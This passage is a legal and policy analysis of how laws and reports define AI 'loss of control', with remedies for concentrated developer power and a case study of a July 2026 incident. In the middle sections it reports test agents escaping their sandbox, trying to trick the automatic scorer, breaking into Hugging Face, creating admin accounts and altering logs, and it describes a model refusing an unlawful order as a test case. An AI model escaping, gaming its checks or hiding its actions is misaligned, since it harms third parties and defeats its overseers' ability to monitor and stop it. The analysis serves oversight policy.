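Public statements are even less precise. In late November 2026, after Axios reported on a debate about whether people should eventually let AI make some decisions for society, executives publicly supported human control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against handing society over or losing "agency and control". Their companies could all stay in charge of their own models without contradicting that. Amodei was more specific. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote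 that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", which implies that company control is not enough. However, he wrote this in a social media post, which does not commit Anthropic to anything.

### Remedies

Proposals for dealing with concentrated control differ in how much control they leave with the developer.

| Remedy | Effect on developer control | Harm it addresses best |
|---|---|---|
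| Outside audit | The developer keeps it, but outsiders can see how the company uses it | Misuse |
| Divided authority inside the firm | The company keeps it, but no one person has all of it | Misuse |
| Competition policy | Each developer keeps control of its own model but has less power over customers | Dependence |
| Public ownership | It passes to the government | Unaccountable private power |
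| Openness | The developer loses it for every downloaded copy | Dependence |

Audits can look for deliberate abuses as well as accidents. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to search models for secret loyalties and AI companies to monitor how their own senior people use the most capable systems. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord recommends similar steps to the industry. An evaluator with an employee's access might notice a suspicious training run that no published report would mention. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and an evaluator can report a problem without having the power to stop it. A law would have to protect the evaluator's access and give someone the power to act on the findings.

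A company can divide authority so that, for example, no executive can change a model's training alone. Boards and trusts can help too. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors. But formal authority may not be enough. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then brought him back within five days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

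The employees had power because the company could not work without them, but that may change. The Straits Times reports that Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Engineers who mostly supervise AI still know what the company is doing and can expose it, but their threat to walk out will be less effective if the AI can keep working without them. Rules that divide authority need to be in place while staff can still insist on them.

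Competition policy reduces dependence on a few companies without taking away anyone's model. Authorities can block mergers, forbid exclusive contracts and make it easier to switch suppliers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not compromise all of those systems. But more competition can speed up the race to develop AI. Competition law could also obstruct a joint pause, because an agreement between rivals to hold back products closely resembles a cartel. Legislators could fix this with a narrow exemption for safety agreements approved by a public authority.

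Public ownership would give voters a formal say, which the other remedies would not. But a government already has an army, police and courts. Owning the best AI as well would shorten the first route to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. A public model that competes with private ones is less risky than a state monopoly. It gives schools and hospitals another supplier and leaves private companies in control of their own models.

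Releasing a model openly does the most to reduce dependence on a few companies, and it makes exclusive access to that model impossible. But nobody can recall the copies, so open release suits models whose misuse society can handle.

Audit and divided authority are the safest first steps for the most dangerous models, because they leave the developer able to stop a model that misbehaves but make it harder for the developer's leaders to misuse one that obeys. These measures would not have given anyone outside Anthropic or OpenAI a say in the pauses of 2026. Giving outsiders a say would require a public authority with the legal power to set the standard a company must meet before it trains its next model, and to check that the company has met it.

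## How do the definitions classify the same events?

Definitions of loss of control differ in how many parties must lose control before a system counts as out of control. Some apply when one named party, such as the developer, has lost it. Others apply only when nobody has it any more. Leaving every other condition aside, the possible tests run from strict to loose:

1. Nobody controls the system.
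2. Neither the developer nor the user controls it.
3. The developer does not control it.
4. At least one of the developer and the user does not control it.

An event that meets one test also meets every test below it on the list but may fail the ones above. A stolen copy of an AI system meets only the last two tests if the thieves can control it.

The International AI Safety Report uses the strictest test. The EU Code refers to "humans", which probably sets the same test but could mean the developer's staff. In California's SB 53, "developer or user" could mean that one of them has lost control or that both have. The AI Kill Switch Act uses intention as its test instead, and most naturally applies when neither the developer nor the operator intended the model's goal.

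Some definitions add conditions about harm, testing or the model's conduct. The definitions also differ on whether what is out of control is one model or many systems taken together. If they differed only in whose control is lost, the International AI Safety Report's definition would cover the fewest events, and the other definitions would cover all of those too.

### Six events and four definitions

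The first event in the table happened in July 2026, and the others are hypothetical. In the third, a criminal downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and directs it throughout an attack on a hospital. In the last, an executive orders a model to break into a competitor's network and the model refuses. The answers are based only on each text's wording about loss of control, so an event marked "no" may still fall under another rule, such as SB 53's clause on weapons.

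| Event | SB 53 | AI Kill Switch Act | EU Code | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models leave a test and break into Hugging Face | No, because there was no death or injury | Disputed, because of the testing exclusion | Yes, if losing one of three abilities is enough | No, because OpenAI could regain control |
| A foreign state steals a model's weights and runs the model competently | Probably not, because the thieves took the model | No, if a thief counts as an operator | No, on the likelier reading of "humans" | No, because the state has control |
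| A developer lawfully publishes a model's weights and a criminal misuses them | Probably not, because the developer gave control away | No, because the criminal intended the goal | No, because the criminal directs the model | No, because the criminal has control |
| Company leaders use an obedient model to seize power | No | No, if the leaders' intentions count as the developer's | No | No |
| A society delegates so much to AI systems that nobody can reverse it | No, because no model evades anyone | No, because each system pursues an intended goal | No, if engineers can still stop each model | Yes, if the systems count together |
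| A model refuses its developer's unlawful order | No, if the refusal harms nobody | Probably, in a high-stakes setting | Only if losing one of three abilities is enough | No, because the developer can retrain or stop the model |

Of these events, the seizure of power comes closest to being excluded by every definition. The AI Kill Switch Act might cover it if a chief executive had secretly trained the model to be loyal to them personally, because the company as a whole would not have intended the model's goal. The Act's definition would not apply if the board had joined the plot.

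Under the bill, a model that refused its developer's order to attack a competitor's network could be out of control, while a model that carried out the attack would not be. This is because one of the bill's examples of loss of control is a model that behaves contrary to its developer's instruction in a high-stakes context. The company might answer that declining to act isn't pursuing a goal. It might also say that it intended the refusal because it had trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, as Claude is meant to do under Anthropic's constitution. But the executive who gave the order presumably intended the model to obey, and the bill does not specify whose intentions count as the developer's.

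The EU Code's definition, which concerns humans losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model, is also ambiguous. The word "or" leaves it unclear whether losing one of these abilities is enough. A developer whose model refuses an order has lost some ability to direct it but can still retrain it or switch it off. There is a good safety argument for treating the loss of one ability as enough, since a model that follows most instructions but cannot be stopped is dangerous. But the Code would then need a way to exclude refusals the developer wanted, perhaps by treating a model as reliably directed when it refuses what its developer trained it to refuse.

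SB 53 oddly treats very similar misuse of hosted and open-weight models differently. On the best reading of the law, a jailbroken hosted model evades its developer's control. When a criminal strips the safeguards from a downloaded copy, there is little control left to evade, because the developer had already given up control of that copy. The state could still use other parts of the law, for example if the model gave expert help with a biological weapon.

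Gradual delegation counts as loss of control only under the International AI Safety Report, even though the report has the strictest of the four tests for who must lose control. Its definition can apply to several systems at once, while the other three apply to one model at a time.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws, in a closed environment without direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to customers, and a more capable research model that it never meant to release.

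Many copies of these models worked as agents on separate tasks. Some may have been impossible. OpenAI found in its August technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Instead of giving up, agents looked for ways to cheat. They used an internal software service to leave one another messages, and from 8 July some of them exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet.

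The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they used login details they had found exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to take over parts of its live infrastructure. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets and reported the attack to the police.

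Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with hosted commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. As users, they had lost the ability to direct the hosted models during an emergency, and they regained that control by using an open-weight model.

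On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's security team to unusual activity in the test environment. On 20 July the team found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created on its systems, and told the public the next day. It found and shut down one last version of the research model on 29 July.

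OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May an internal team saw an agent using the message system and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal service. They took it offline and blocked the known flaws. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents got out again the next day. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

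*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message system and about 700 had joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents' most common aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave some questions out of the inquiry, including how well the company's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

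For about twelve days, OpenAI could not be said to be directing these agents. It could probably have stopped them at any point, since it did so soon after it understood what they were doing. The problem was mainly that it didn't know what they were doing, which in Chin and colleagues' terms is a failure of the sensing part of the control loop. The incident may therefore count as loss of control under the EU Code but not under the International AI Safety Report, which requires that there be no clear or practical way to regain control.

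### Why nobody had to report it

The choice between developer, operator and user makes no difference here, because OpenAI's staff built the models, ran them and set the tasks. Hugging Face had none of these roles, and its loss of control over its own servers would not count under any of the four definitions.

In California, harm was the main obstacle to treating the attack as reportable. A senior official in the governor's emergency office testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, a 2024 bill that was vetoed, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

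SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites this exclusion as a further reason, but ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, measures hacking. Some agents tried to alter logs and disguise what they had done, so a prosecutor could argue that the exclusion did not apply.

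Among other conditions, the deception would still have to target the developer's controls or monitoring. The METR and Redwood investigators found that agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. It is not obvious whether an automatic scorer counts as one of the developer's controls.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act because the main model had never gone on sale. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and its duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol weakens this argument a little because OpenAI sells a version of it, but the investigators estimated that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

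Another OpenAI incident did lead to a European report. Agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the EU Code gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm. There is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without doing measurable damage. The Commission would not say when OpenAI had sent its report.

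### Does the testing exclusion cover an escape?

Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, but they had not written the bill in response to it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

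The bill covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the incident would fall outside the law. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* says only that it may not qualify. That caution seems right, because the text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment". OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's live servers, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, so the agents' actions there were not red-teaming as the bill defines it.

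OpenAI could still rely on "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The agents were working on ExploitGym tasks the whole time, and their cheating did not make the testing unstructured. One might also say that the definition describes how a company sets up a test, regardless of what happens afterwards.

But if "other structured testing" included tests that had reached the outside world, the condition about a controlled environment would have no effect, because a company whose red-teaming failed it could claim the exclusion by calling the work "other structured testing". Courts generally avoid readings that make part of a law pointless, and they often limit a general phrase that follows a specific one to similar things.

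The purpose of the exclusion also supports a narrow reading. Testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and they would do so less often if they had to report every instance to the government. That is a good reason to exempt what happens inside a laboratory, but not to exempt break-ins at other companies.

On the better reading, the exclusion would not have exempted the attack on Hugging Face. But the company first decides whether to report, and OpenAI would have had a respectable argument for not reporting. The exclusion would matter less for some of the earlier events. On 13 May, for example, an agent that was being trained, not tested, used someone else's exposed Hugging Face token to search for a file.

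That the research model was unreleased is a separate obstacle if the bill covers only systems that companies offer to third parties, as Broadband Breakfast reads it. The bill's text is less clear, because it includes the third-party condition in its definition of a covered company but defines covered technology only by whether the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. A company that qualified through one product might therefore have to report an incident involving an internal model above that threshold.

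Congress could settle the main question by limiting the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the controlled environment. This would remove the exemption for escapes while keeping it for ordinary red-teaming. Küsters proposes something similar for Europe, where the Commission could set out how companies must report serious incidents that arise from testing before release. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

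### Three repairs to the wording

Closing the testing loophole would not settle whose control a definition protects. Legislators could settle this by naming in each clause who holds control, creating separate categories of loss, or requiring that accountable people have control. The next table shows how each change would classify the six events, assuming the clause in the first column names the developer.

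| Event | Name the holder | Separate categories | Accountable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Loss | Developer loss | Loss, until OpenAI stopped the agents |
| Theft by a foreign state | Loss | Developer and government loss | Depends on whom the state answers to |
| Misused open-weight release | Loss, unless consent matters | Government loss | Loss |
| Seizure of power by company leaders | No loss | Government and societal loss | Loss |
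| Irreversible delegation | No loss | Societal loss | Loss |
| Refusal of an unlawful order | Loss | Developer loss | No loss, if accountable people can still stop the model |

Naming who holds control is the smallest change. A clause might apply when "the developer can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the model", and legislators could add a separate clause for the operator. The German broadcaster DW named the holder when it reported that "Open AI lost control" in the July incident. Among published methods, the one by Barrett and colleagues comes closest, because analysts must map who controls what before looking for ways control could fail.

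Naming the holder of control would end the dispute over "developer or user" and give the FRONTIER Act's undefined "loss of control" a meaning that engineers could test. It would also make cases harder to prove in one respect, because a regulator would have to show that a particular company had lost control, and the company would hold most of the evidence. Clauses that named the user would have to exclude ordinary refusals, or every request the AI declined would count as an incident. Naming the holder would not help with irreversible delegation, which has no single holder. Barrett and colleagues leave systems without a single controller to future work.

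With separate categories, one event could count as several kinds of loss of control, with a different body responsible for each. A developer would report its own loss of control to its regulator. The regulator would tell the legislature when it could no longer inspect a model or have it stopped. An independent body, such as a national audit office, would report on whether public services could still manage without the AI systems they use. The EU Code partly follows this approach, but it makes the developer responsible for assessing both loss of control and concentration of power.

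The advantage of naming who lost control is clearest in the theft, where the company and its government have each lost something and need to respond differently. A developer's loss of control would also no longer imply that something bad had happened, so a regulator could record an AI's refusal of an unlawful order and take no action.

However, a category for governments losing control would need a baseline. California's officials never had the right to be told about the Hugging Face attack, so they could not have lost it. LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and more visibility into companies' internal use of AI. Regulators would need powers like these before anyone could sensibly measure whether they were losing them.

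Societal loss would be the hardest category to enforce. It has no moment of discovery that could start a 15-day deadline. An audit office could test parts of it, for instance by checking whether a tax authority could process returns for a month without its AI systems, but no single test would show that a society had lost the ability to change course. Leaders who had used AI to take over a government would also be unlikely to let its auditors report it.

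If the definition required accountable control, a model would be out of control unless people who answer to courts, voters or other independent institutions could direct, correct or stop it. This standard resembles the idea of meaningful human control and Amodei's statement that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, though neither is a draft legal definition.

Of the three repairs, only this one counts the seizure of power as a loss of control but not the refusal of an unlawful order, which is how most people would see them. It would also cover irreversible delegation even if no model had gone rogue.

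It is hard to decide who is accountable, and to whom. If an elected government's spies stole a model from another country, they would be accountable to their own voters but not to that country's people. A court applying the definition might have to rule on whether a foreign government was legitimate. In a country with no AI law, every hosted frontier model might fail the test from the start, however well it behaved.

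A more practical version would test for specific powers, such as whether a court or regulator independent of the company can find out what a model is doing and have it stopped within, say, 24 hours. Officials could check this with an unannounced drill. But the drill would show only that the powers existed that day, and the model would pass even if the company's leaders already controlled the regulator.
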